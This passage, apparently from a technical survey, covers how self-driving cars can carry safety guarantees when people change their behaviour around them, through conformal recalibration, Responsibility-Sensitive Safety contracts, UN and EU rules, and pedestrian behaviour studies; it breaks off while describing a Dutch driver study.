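The certificate also assumes that filtering the car's actions doesn't change the distribution of encounters. The simulations ran with the filter on, so they include the fixed opponent's responses to it, but not any change in the opponent's policy. Once a filtered car is on the road, people may discover that it gives way when it is unsure about them, and start to move in ways that keep it unsure. Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may no longer hold if the filter substantially changes people's behaviour, and suggests extending it with conformal methods designed for such shifts.

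## Recalibrating a statistical guarantee as people respond

A certificate like Hu's may no longer hold if people start to move differently once the car is on the road. Several research groups therefore measure people's behaviour again each time the ego agent's plan changes, and adjust the safety margin to match. This approach requires records of how wrong earlier predictions were and some limit on how strongly people respond to a new plan, but it doesn't require an action bound or a list of types.

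### From recorded errors to a safety radius

Conformal prediction turns past prediction errors into a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, used it to plan around pedestrians. The basic method has four steps:

1. Record K pedestrian trajectories that played no part in training the predictor.
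2. Run the predictor on each recording and measure its error, which is the distance between the predicted position and the real one.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability δ, take the error in place (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This value, a quantile of the errors, is the safety radius.
4. Plan a path that stays away from the person's predicted position by the usual safe distance plus the radius.

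With 99 recordings and a δ of 10%, the radius is the 90th smallest error. Suppose this is 0.8 metres and the car must stay at least half a metre from people. The car then stays at least 1.3 metres from the person's predicted position, so the real gap is at least half a metre whenever the prediction is off by 0.8 metres or less.

The guarantee holds because a new pedestrian's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This is true even for a bad predictor, which just produces a large radius. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, add that if the errors vary continuously, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(K + 1), which is one percentage point here.

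A path has to be safe at every time step, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability among the steps. With 20 steps and an overall failure probability of 10%, each step gets 0.5%, and the method returns an infinite radius if there are fewer than 199 recordings. Later papers often take the largest error along each trajectory instead, which gives a single radius for the entire path and makes the region a tube around it.

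The ranking argument requires the new trajectory to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Independent encounters under the same conditions meet this requirement. Lindemann and colleagues meet it by assuming that the robot's actions don't change how people move. They argue that this is roughly true of a car that drives conservatively enough not to disturb pedestrians, but in the slow-car example, conservative driving drew people into the road.

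### How a new plan changes the errors

In another invented example, a car uses a radius of 2 metres, and the measured 90% quantile of pedestrians' errors is 0.8 metres, so the company cuts the radius to 0.8 metres. The car now passes closer to people, and some of them dodge it. If each metre taken off the radius adds 25 centimetres to the quantile, the quantile rises to 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.1 metres, and a radius of 0.8 metres no longer covers 90% of people.

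This is an endogenous distribution shift. The radius determines the plan, the plan affects people's behaviour, and their behaviour determines what the radius should be.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show that the same circle can make a safe machine unsafe even when nobody else is present. A machine must stay on one side of a line, but its model has the direction of its controls backwards. During data collection, a fixed command moves the machine away from the line, so every run is safe and calibration gives a valid bound on the model's error. The new controller adds that bound as a safety margin. Near the line, it issues a command that should push the machine away according to the model but instead pushes it across, and a larger margin makes it cross faster.

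### Performative prediction

Statisticians studied this feedback loop before roboticists did. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, deploy it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that results from deploying it, so retraining would return the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to such a model if a small change to the model causes a small enough change in the data, and if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may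 never converge.

In the invented example, repeated recalibration settles. The radius goes from 2 metres to 0.8, then 1.1, 1.025 and 1.044, and approaches 1.04 metres, where the measured quantile equals the radius in use. But before it settles, the car drives among real pedestrians with a radius of 0.8 metres, which is too small.

A stable result also may not be a good one. A radius can be right for the behaviour it causes even though a different plan would have made people easier to predict. *Performative Prediction* treats stability and optimality as separate goals, but proves that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where those conditions don't hold and retraining converges to the worst possible model.

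The theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption fails when people get used to a car over several months, even if the company never updates the software.

### When the loop settles

Binny and Dixit applied this theory to vehicles that plan around one another. They describe the loop with two sensitivities. L_MPC measures how much everyone's movements change when the radius changes, and L_CP measures how much the calibrated radius changes when the movements do. (MPC, or model predictive control, is a planner that recomputes its path at every step.) Binny and Dixit prove that the loop converges to a single fixed point if

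L_MPC × L_CP < 1

Each round multiplies any remaining discrepancy by at most this product. In the invented example the product is 0.25, so a discrepancy of 1 metre shrinks to 25 centimetres and then to about 6. With a product of 1.2, a discrepancy of 10 centimetres could grow to 12 and then to more than 14.

They argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That seems optimistic for a quantile. Suppose 91% of people stay within 0.3 metres of the prediction and 9% jump back 2 metres. The 90% quantile is 0.3 metres. If another 2% start to jump back, the quantile rises to 2 metres, although the average error rises by only about 3 centimetres. The theorem's measure of change behaves like that average, so L_CP would be about 50 here. Any convergence proof of this kind has to rule out such gaps in the distribution of errors.

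The experiments used simulated vehicles that started around a circle and had to cross it within 30 seconds. Only the ego agent used a safety radius in the two-vehicle experiments, while all three vehicles used one in the three-vehicle experiments. Each method had the same total amount of calibration data.

| Calibration | Two vehicles: positions outside region (target at most 15%) | Two vehicles: successful runs | Three vehicles: positions outside region (target at most 10%) | Three vehicles: successful runs |
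|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radius | – | 57% | – | 24.5% |
| Once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated, same predictor | 12.35% | 96.5% | 11.03% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, retrained predictor | 4.1% | 97% | 7.1% | 97% |

One-time calibration made the radius far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three. With two vehicles, there were no collisions, so the 9.5% of runs that failed must have hit the time limit. Binny and Dixit attribute the lower success rate to deadlocks. With three vehicles, 40.4% of positions fell outside a region that should have missed at most 10%. The errors probably differ because a single cautious vehicle leaves the other free to drive straight, which is easy to predict, whereas three cautious vehicles all take detours that the predictor has not seen. An engineer therefore can't correct for the shift by always adding a fixed amount to the radius.

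Even with 40.4% of positions outside the region, only 2.33% of the three-vehicle runs under one-time calibration included a collision, because the vehicles keep replanning and a wrong prediction often concerns someone who isn't in the way.

Repeating the calibration brought coverage close to the target, but with three vehicles and an unchanged predictor it still missed slightly, at 11.03%. That version also failed to stay settled. It met the stopping rule after four rounds, but when the researchers let it continue, the radii began to change again and oscillated. The oscillation was stronger when they smoothed the updates less. Binny and Dixit conclude that the fixed point was unstable. Their safety guarantee applies at the fixed point, so a loop that pauses near it and moves away has no guarantee to offer. (Learners that never settle at all are a wider problem.)

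Safety can also get worse during recalibration. With two vehicles and an unchanged predictor, the first calibration eliminated collisions, but the next one shrank the radius and the collision rate rose to 6.5%, before falling to 2.5% and then 0.5%. These simulated collisions harmed no one, but on a street each round would involve real encounters.

*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) had earlier used a similar loop for robots in crowds. The loop alternates between planning a path and recalibrating predictions of how people would respond to it. The method balanced efficiency and social awareness well in simulation, but its guarantee also applies only after convergence.

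### A guarantee for every update

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set out to keep the guarantee during the intermediate rounds as well. They call each round an episode. In each one, the ego agent runs its current plan many times and measures the quantile q of people's errors. Before switching to a new plan, it adds an allowance for how much those errors could grow because of the switch:

r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r_old|

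The gain κ is again a product of two sensitivities. One is how much the plan changes per metre of radius, and the other is how much people's paths change when the plan does. The smallest radius that satisfies the inequality, when q is no larger than the old radius, is

r_new = (q + κ · r_old) / (1 + κ)

With an old radius of 2 metres, a measured quantile of 0.8 metres and a gain of 0.25, the rule gives a new radius of (0.8 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.04 metres. This adds an allowance of 24 centimetres to the measured quantile, a quarter of the 96 centimetres by which the radius shrinks. Repeated recalibration settled at the same radius in the invented example. The rule reaches it in one step because the allowance is set for people who respond as strongly as the gain allows, as they do in that example. If people respond less, the next measured quantile will be below 1.04 metres and the radius can shrink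 further.

A higher gain means smaller steps. With a gain of 0.6, the new radius would be 1.25 metres. If the measured quantile is larger than the old radius, the radius has to grow, which works only if the gain is below 1. Otherwise, each metre added to the radius could add a metre or more to people's errors, and the radius might never be large enough to cover them.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes near. They deliberately used a predictor that ignores this reaction. Each episode had 1,000 runs, and the target was 90% coverage. To allow for an unlucky sample, their formula uses the 939th smallest of the 1,000 errors, a stricter quantile than the 900th that the target suggests.

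Under the new rule, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres and coverage never fell below the target. Under naive recalibration, which sets the new radius equal to the latest quantile, coverage dropped to near zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. Two methods that never updated their quantile ended with a radius of about 0.54 metres and also had coverage near zero. They found more efficient paths, so an engineer who looked only at performance would have preferred them.

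Near-zero coverage means that almost every pedestrian left the tube at some point, not that the car hit them. In this simulation, people leave the tube by backing away from the car, which often makes a collision less likely. The test therefore shows clearly that the certificate failed, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous the failure was.

The second test flew a quadcopter among five others. The radius started at 8 metres, fell to 3.82 after one episode and reached about 1 metre by the fifth. All the methods, including those without a valid guarantee, were safe in 100% of runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions among agents like themselves, so they hardly changed their behaviour when the ego agent changed its plan. The result shows that the rule can reduce needless caution, but it doesn't test safety when the other agents'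 behaviour shifts strongly.

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the idea to teams of cooperating robots. They calibrate on whole missions because errors within a team depend on one another. A designer might require, for example, that at least four of five robots keep their tracking errors within bounds throughout a mission. Like Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, they guarantee coverage after each update, not only at a fixed point.

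### What the update rule asks of people

The first assumption is that the starting radius is safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider this natural because one can usually pick a radius large enough for any plan. That may be true in open space, but a person walking at up to 1.5 metres per second can be anywhere within 7.5 metres of their starting point after five seconds, and a car that must keep that distance from everyone can't use most streets. The starting radius therefore brings back the worst-case assumption, and with it the frozen robot problem, for at least the first episode.

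The next assumption is that a small change in the plan causes only a small change in anyone's path. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross violates this assumption. If they step out whenever the car is slower than some threshold, a tiny reduction in speed can switch their path from along the pavement to across the road, and no moderate gain can bound a change that large.

Even when responses are smooth, the gain is hard to establish. Small differences can build up over a run, so the theoretical bound on people's sensitivity grows exponentially with the run's length. If a difference in someone's path can grow by 10% per time step, it can grow more than a hundredfold over 50 steps, the length of the car-pedestrian runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be far too cautious and suggest estimating the sensitivity from data, with some loss of confidence. But this requires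 testing a range of radii to see how people react, so the company would have to either drive close to people before it had a certificate for doing so or rely on a simulator to reproduce their reactions accurately.

The proof of safety in each episode requires a gain κ below 1, but the proof of convergence requires one below 1/3. In the worst case, each episode multiplies the distance from the final radius by 2κ/(1 − κ), apart from sampling error. This factor is 0.67 for a gain of 0.25 but 3 for a gain of 0.6, the value in the quadcopter study, so the theorem doesn't explain why the quadcopter's radius settled. It probably settled because the worst case arises only when the radius has to grow. While the radius shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 for a gain of 0.6, which is low enough for convergence.

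The method also assumes that episodes repeat. In the car-pedestrian study, the car repeats the same planned movements 1,000 times, against pedestrians who follow the same response rule and differ only by chance. A shuttle that passes one crossing all day comes fairly close to this, but a robotaxi doesn't, because each street has its own layout and mix of people. Even the shuttle meets many of the same people every day, so their reactions are not independent, and their response rule may change between episodes, which the gain doesn't allow for.

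Finally, a 90% target is far too low for a street. At the 0.1% limit from the slow-car example, and with the 95% confidence used in these experiments, the correction of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues would require about 1.5 million runs per episode. The sharper formula that Cherenson and Panagou use reduces this to about 3,000. The 95% confidence also applies to each episode separately, so over 20 episodes the chance that every calibration is valid could be as low as 36%.

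### Reweighting, adapting and generating data

Other methods deal with changing behaviour without a gain, but each has a drawback. Adaptive conformal prediction enlarges the prediction region after misses and shrinks it after successes. It works under arbitrary shifts but guarantees coverage only on average over time, as Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Environments Shift*. A system could meet a 90% target by covering everyone for nine months and nobody in the tenth.

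Weighted conformal prediction keeps the old recordings and gives more weight to those that resemble behaviour under the new plan. Setting the weights requires knowing how much more or less likely each trajectory is under that plan. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to calculate, which has limited the use of these methods in practice, particularly with high-dimensional data. Weighting also can't make up for behaviour missing from the recordings, as was the case with the fast-car logs.

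Rahaman and colleagues instead link behaviour to something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model on data from different conditions, use it to produce synthetic trajectories for the current condition, and enlarge the radius to allow for the model's errors. This method suits shifts with an outside cause. It would handle a shift caused by the car's own plan only if the observed factors included the plan or people's familiarity with it.

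### How strong a response can be

In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (November 2026) identify a limit on methods that recalibrate until the system settles. They measure sensitivity by L, the largest change in the probability of any event per unit of change in the predictor. If L is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee coverage at the stable point in every environment with that sensitivity, unless it returns a region that contains every possible outcome.

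Their proof compares two environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. For example, suppose a car approaching a crossing predicts what share of people will step out and drives accordingly. In one town the true share is always 0.1 percentage points higher than predicted, and in another it is always 0.1 points lower. If the car predicts 50%, the true shares are 50.1% and 49.9%. Yet if the prediction is repeatedly updated, nearly everyone ends up stepping out in the first town and nearly nobody in the second. A region calibrated on a limited sample therefore can't be valid in both towns and still be informative.

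When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but needs roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is four times as much at L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro also prove that if a predictor is within a distance ε of the stable point, fresh calibration gives coverage at the stable point that falls short by at most L × ε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, the shortfall is at most two percentage points.

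They tested the theory on simulated data and on credit scoring, not on robots, and their L is not interchangeable with the gain κ, which concerns distances in metres. The impossibility result is about methods that must work in every environment with a given sensitivity, so a method may still work in a particular town where conditions happen to be favourable. But if a company can't show that its pedestrians respond weakly enough, the only region sure to be valid is the one that contains everything they might do, which leaves the planner with the worst case again.

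## Shared rules: safety on condition that others do their part

Drivers manage without assuming the worst because they rely on rules. On an ordinary two-way road, cars pass within a couple of metres of each other at high speed, and each driver trusts the other to stay in lane. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turned this trust into a mathematical guarantee called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS guarantees that a car will never cause a collision, though it may still be in one that someone else causes. It also guarantees that there will be no collisions at all if everyone follows the rules.

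They turned to rules partly because they doubted that they could demonstrate safety statistically. They wanted at most one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than human drivers. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. They argue that simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may miss how people react to the next, which is another case of endogenous distribution shift.

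### Five rules and a following distance

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It puts five informal rules into mathematical form:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if someone fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

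The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_own) − v_f² / (2 a_lead)

If the result is negative, d_min is zero. The four terms are:

- v_r ρ is the distance the rear car covers at its current speed v_r during its response time ρ.
- ½ a_acc ρ² is the extra distance if it accelerates at a_acc during that time.
- The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached, if it brakes at a_own, the least braking it commits to.
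- The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping from speed v_f, if it brakes at a_lead, the hardest braking the rear car allows for.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car has a response time of 1 second, may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared during it, and then brakes at at least 4 metres per second squared. The front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must stay at least 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres behind.

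The proof uses the worst case these limits allow, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car brakes less sharply, so once it is faster than the front car, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and a distance above d_min prevents a collision at both moments. If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must begin braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved that this part of RSS is safe, using theorem-proving software.

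RSS is thus still a worst-case analysis, with the actual gap minus d_min as V, but its action bound comes from the rules of the road. If the front car can brake at 12 metres per second squared, the required distance rises from 56.5 to 64.8 metres. If it could stop instantly, the distance would be 81.5 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because traffic couldn't flow normally under it. With the original braking assumption and a response time of 0.3 seconds, a value cited by Hasuo (2022) in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, the distance falls to about 34 metres.

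### A contract between road users

Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee an assume-guarantee contract. As *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) explains, a component's guarantee holds as long as its environment satisfies the stated assumption. Hasuo sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in this form. Each rule has a condition that the car can check immediately and a response, such as braking. The designer must prove that the response prevents a collision if others do their duty, and must also show that the response is responsible driving, so that others can rely on it.

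The proof works forward in time, so it is not circular, even though each car's safety depends on the others' good behaviour. The cars start at safe distances. If everyone has followed the rules so far, the required responses prevent a collision over the next stretch of time, and the same argument then applies to the stretch after that.

The contract also removes some of the conflicts that arise when a worst-case filter checks other agents one at a time. In the earlier lorry example, a car had to brake at 6 metres per second squared to stop before a crossing, but a lorry 5 metres behind could brake at only 4. With no response delay, the RSS formula requires the lorry to stay 18 − 12 = 6 metres back. The lorry is a metre too close and has already broken the rule, so the car must stop for the crossing. RSS never requires a car to speed up to escape someone behind it, so the car can work out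 its duty to each neighbour separately and follow the strictest, although the lorry may still hit it.

Hasuo describes how to use RSS as a safety filter that carries out the required response when the RSS condition is about to fail. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) extends the logic to fallbacks such as pulling over. But each rule covers one type of situation, and real roads have a huge number of types. Where no rule applies, the car relies on its ordinary planner, without a proof of safety.

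### How the contract prevents freezing

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot protect itself if all the cars around it steer into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. RSS allows it to drive because the others have a duty not to steer into it.

The same reasoning lets a car pass a person standing at the kerb, which it could never do under the strict worst case. If the person has a red light and the car has a green one, the car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that the person will stay on the pavement. If they step out while the car can still stop, it must brake. If they step out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the car isn't responsible under RSS.

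On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and the car must allow for a standing person to set off in any direction, but the contract still limits how far it must assume they will move. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the person needs only 50 centimetres of space. The calculation assumes that the person starts to stop after half a second, which a child chasing a ball may not do.

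### Blame and safety

Critics object that avoiding blame isn't the same as being safe. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* predicts that cars using RSS would be responsible for accidents at one-thousandth the rate of human-driven cars. That figure leaves out every crash that is someone else's fault under the rules, including a crash with a pedestrian who steps out too late. Manufacturers also have a stake in how the rules assign blame, and Hasuo presents a clear limit on their liability as one of the benefits of RSS.

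The usual reply is the fifth rule of Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. It requires a car to swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, even if this breaks rules about lane markings, provided the swerve doesn't cause another crash.

In the following-distance example, suppose the rear car keeps its 56.5 metres but the front car brakes at 12 metres per second squared instead of 8. If the rear car brakes at only 4, it hits the front car at about 8 metres per second. The fifth rule requires it to brake harder if it can, and 4.7 would be enough to avoid the collision. But the rule doesn't guarantee that a way out exists. The car also plans its escape by assuming that the other agent will continue its current manoeuvre, which is a much weaker basis than a worst-case bound.

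### Who sets the numbers

The contract depends on numbers such as a_lead, and a car can't measure the brakes of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, with different ones for robotic cars, human drivers and icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving also depends on what a society accepts. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 56.5 metres is almost three seconds long, and in heavy traffic other drivers may well move into it.

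Another approach is to learn from recorded driving how people share responsibility. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a control barrier function, a safety margin that may shrink only slowly when it is small. Suppose the margin between two cars is 4 metres and may shrink by at most 2 metres per second. If it would shrink by 3 metres per second with neither driver acting, the drivers must together reduce that rate by at least 1 metre per second.

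Under a worst-case filter, the ego agent must supply all of this, plus enough to cancel anything harmful the other driver might do. Under an even split, each driver must supply 0.5. Cosner and colleagues add a learned adjustment γ to each driver's share. If γ is 0.3 for the driver behind and −0.3 for the one in front, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The guarantee holds if the adjustments add up to at least zero and both drivers supply their shares.

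The researchers learned γ from recordings of traffic in Boston. In line with common sense, the learned values assigned more responsibility to the car behind and to a car waiting at a junction while another crosses. The researchers then tested three filters in 120 ten-second simulations, using a car deliberately designed to accelerate too readily.

| Filter | Recorded driving that breaks its constraint | Safety violations in simulation | Distance score |
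|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 43.99% | 0.833% | 290 |
| Even split | 8.13% | 2.50% | 309 |
| Learned split | 9.51% | 0.833% | 308 |

The first column shows how far the worst case is from the way people drive. The safety results are much weaker evidence, since the percentages correspond to only one, three and one of 120 simulations. The study left out pedestrians and used data from traffic between human drivers, who may leave more of the work to a car they know is automated. Learning from data can also turn a bad habit into a norm. In a city where everyone tailgates, the car behind would get a smaller share of the responsibility.

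### What standards and regulators ask for

Standards bodies have adopted the idea of stated assumptions more readily than any particular numbers. *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation by a working group of the engineering association IEEE, discusses whether a car should assume that someone could jump into the road at any moment, or only what is reasonably foreseeable. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, follows the second approach and lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider in various scenarios. The working group has since completed an amendment and a guide to finding suitable values. The group states that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

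Designers can also limit where the car drives. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, including places, road types, speed limits, weather and the kinds of road users present. UN Regulation 157, as MarkLines reproduces it, allows automated lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. As long as pedestrians obey the ban, the car doesn't need to assume anything about when one will step out. But an ODD doesn't specify how the road users inside it behave. An April 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would correct draft UN wording for this reason.

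The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They require that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", according to the draft quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This is close to the central guarantee of RSS, but the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor the car once it is on the road. So the manufacturer proposes its own assumptions about other people, and the authorities judge whether those assumptions are good enough.

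The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance from 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they apply this benchmark and allow for national differences. The rules are not yet binding everywhere. A United Nations notice (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object to the version for states that approve vehicles before sale. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it. Sidley notes that the other version, a global technical regulation, doesn't automatically change US law. China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

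### People who break the rules

A contract works badly when people don't know its terms or ignore them. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) weakens the assumption to allow for drivers who sometimes break the law, as long as they put nothing above safety. The weaker assumption covers someone who crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist, but not a drunk driver or a toddler.

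Regulators have received similar complaints. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that draft EU rules took too little account of pedestrians and cyclists and did not systematically include wheelchair and e-scooter users. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make clear that "other road users" include children and animals, who can't be expected to follow traffic rules or respond predictably to a car's signals. The manufacturer's safety case would then have to allow for them wherever they are relevant.

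The EU has already gone further for automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car that parks itself to avoid all collisions with anyone who crosses its path or cuts in, setting aside the limits in the general EU rules. It also caps the speed at 30 kilometres per hour. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared from that speed needs almost 6 metres to stop, so it must go slower wherever someone could appear closer than that. On an ordinary street, the same duty would require a car to drive very slowly past every parked van, and people who came to expect such caution might step out more often.

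## How people change their behaviour around machines that yield

Engineers build most models of pedestrians and drivers from records of how people deal with human drivers. These models stay valid for self-driving cars only if people treat those cars the same way. Game theory predicts that they won't once they know the cars reliably yield. Experiments support the main step of that argument, but they provide much less evidence of how far behaviour changes on real streets over months or years.

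### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the road as a game of chicken. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but the pedestrian has far more to lose from a collision.

Millard-Ball explained the reasoning in an earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Today, pedestrians usually wait even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver and obeys the law, so people can walk out in front of it wherever it has room to brake.

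Suppose crossing first is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and being hit is worth −100. If the car fails to yield with probability p, stepping out is worth

(1 − p) − 100p = 1 − 101p

Stepping out is therefore worthwhile when p is below 1/101, or just under 1%. The table shows what happens if everyone knows p and acts on it.

| Chance that the car fails to yield | Value of stepping out | Pedestrian's choice | Collisions per 1,000 encounters |
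|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.05 | wait | 0 |
| 2% | −1.02 | wait | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.495 | step out | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.899 | step out | 1 |

Nobody steps out in front of the car that fails to yield 2% of the time, so it never hits anyone. People do step out in front of the car that fails 0.5% of the time, and it hits five of them in every 1,000 encounters, even though it is four times as reliable.

Suppose a company certifies the car that has a 0.5% risk when someone steps out, using records of human-driven traffic in which 2% of people do so. The certified risk is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or 0.01% per encounter. Once people learn how reliable the car is, they all step out and the risk rises to 0.5%, fifty times the certified figure. The certified figure was correct only while people didn't know how reliable the car was. A worst-case certificate avoids this error by stating the risk when everyone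 steps out.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In a similar example, Şahin and colleagues assign −1 to waiting and −1,000 to a crash, and their pedestrian steps out only if the car fails less than 0.2% of the time. People also act on the failure rate they expect, which may be wrong. In the slow-car example, 5% of step-outs ended in a collision, so by this calculation the people who stepped out must have thought the car was much safer than it was.

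If everyone had the same threshold, a tiny improvement in the car could lead everyone in a town to step out instead of waiting. But people differ in how much they value their time and fear injury, so the change would probably be more gradual.

### Pedestrians in experiments

Şahin and colleagues used a virtual-reality experiment to test the central step of the argument, that people respond to the risk they believe they face. They told participants beforehand that automated cars always stop and that human drivers may not, so that participants would behave like people who had had years to get used to the cars. On average, participants crossed in front of an automated car 73% of the time and in front of a human driver 26% of the time.

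Participants could also signal to a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. When Şahin and colleagues excluded the trials in which the risk from the human driver was unknown, the difference nearly vanished, with 71% crossing in front of automated cars and 72% in front of human drivers. This fits the crossing game well. But because participants had been told what to believe, the experiment can't show whether real pedestrians would form the same beliefs on their own.

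Participants also responded to other people. They crossed 38% of the time when alone, 16% when a police officer was present and 74% when another pedestrian started to cross. The police result gives some support to shared rules, provided someone enforces them. The effect of the other pedestrian suggests that a few bold people could change how everyone on a street behaves.

Survey results are similar. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations. Stated intentions are weak evidence of how people behave at the roadside.

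*Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020), an earlier study, found the opposite. People waited longer before crossing among automated vehicles, which the researchers attributed to unfamiliarity. Both results could be right if people are cautious at first and become bolder with experience, but the experiments and participants differed. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) warns that participants may step straight into the road because they expect a simulated car always to stop.

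Researchers have disguised ordinary cars as driverless ones to study people on real streets. In *Ghost Driver*, a study of 67 people, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and drove past pedestrians and cyclists on the Stanford campus. Pedestrians reported seeing no driver, yet they handled the encounter smoothly unless the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

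Hidden-driver studies have had mixed results. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) cites two studies, including *Ghost Driver*, in which people crossed much as they do in front of human drivers, and a third in which they felt less comfortable. It also notes that the cars in such studies drive slowly for safety, so they cover a narrow range of vehicle behaviour.

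Large, Harvey and colleagues (*On face value*, 2025) used the same disguise in the UK to test displays that showed people what the car was about to do. They filmed 520 pedestrians and surveyed 64, and many pedestrians said they still relied on the car's movements. This supports models in which people react to speed and distance in a fixed way, because that reaction can carry over from human-driven cars to automated ones. But a brief encounter with an unfamiliar car can't show what people do once they have learned that it always stops.

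### Drivers who cut in

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest field evidence on drivers. On a quiet road in the Netherlands, 18 people drove their own cars and repeatedly met the same test car. Sometimes it looked ordinary, and sometimes it had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. A professional driver tried to drive it the same way in both cases.

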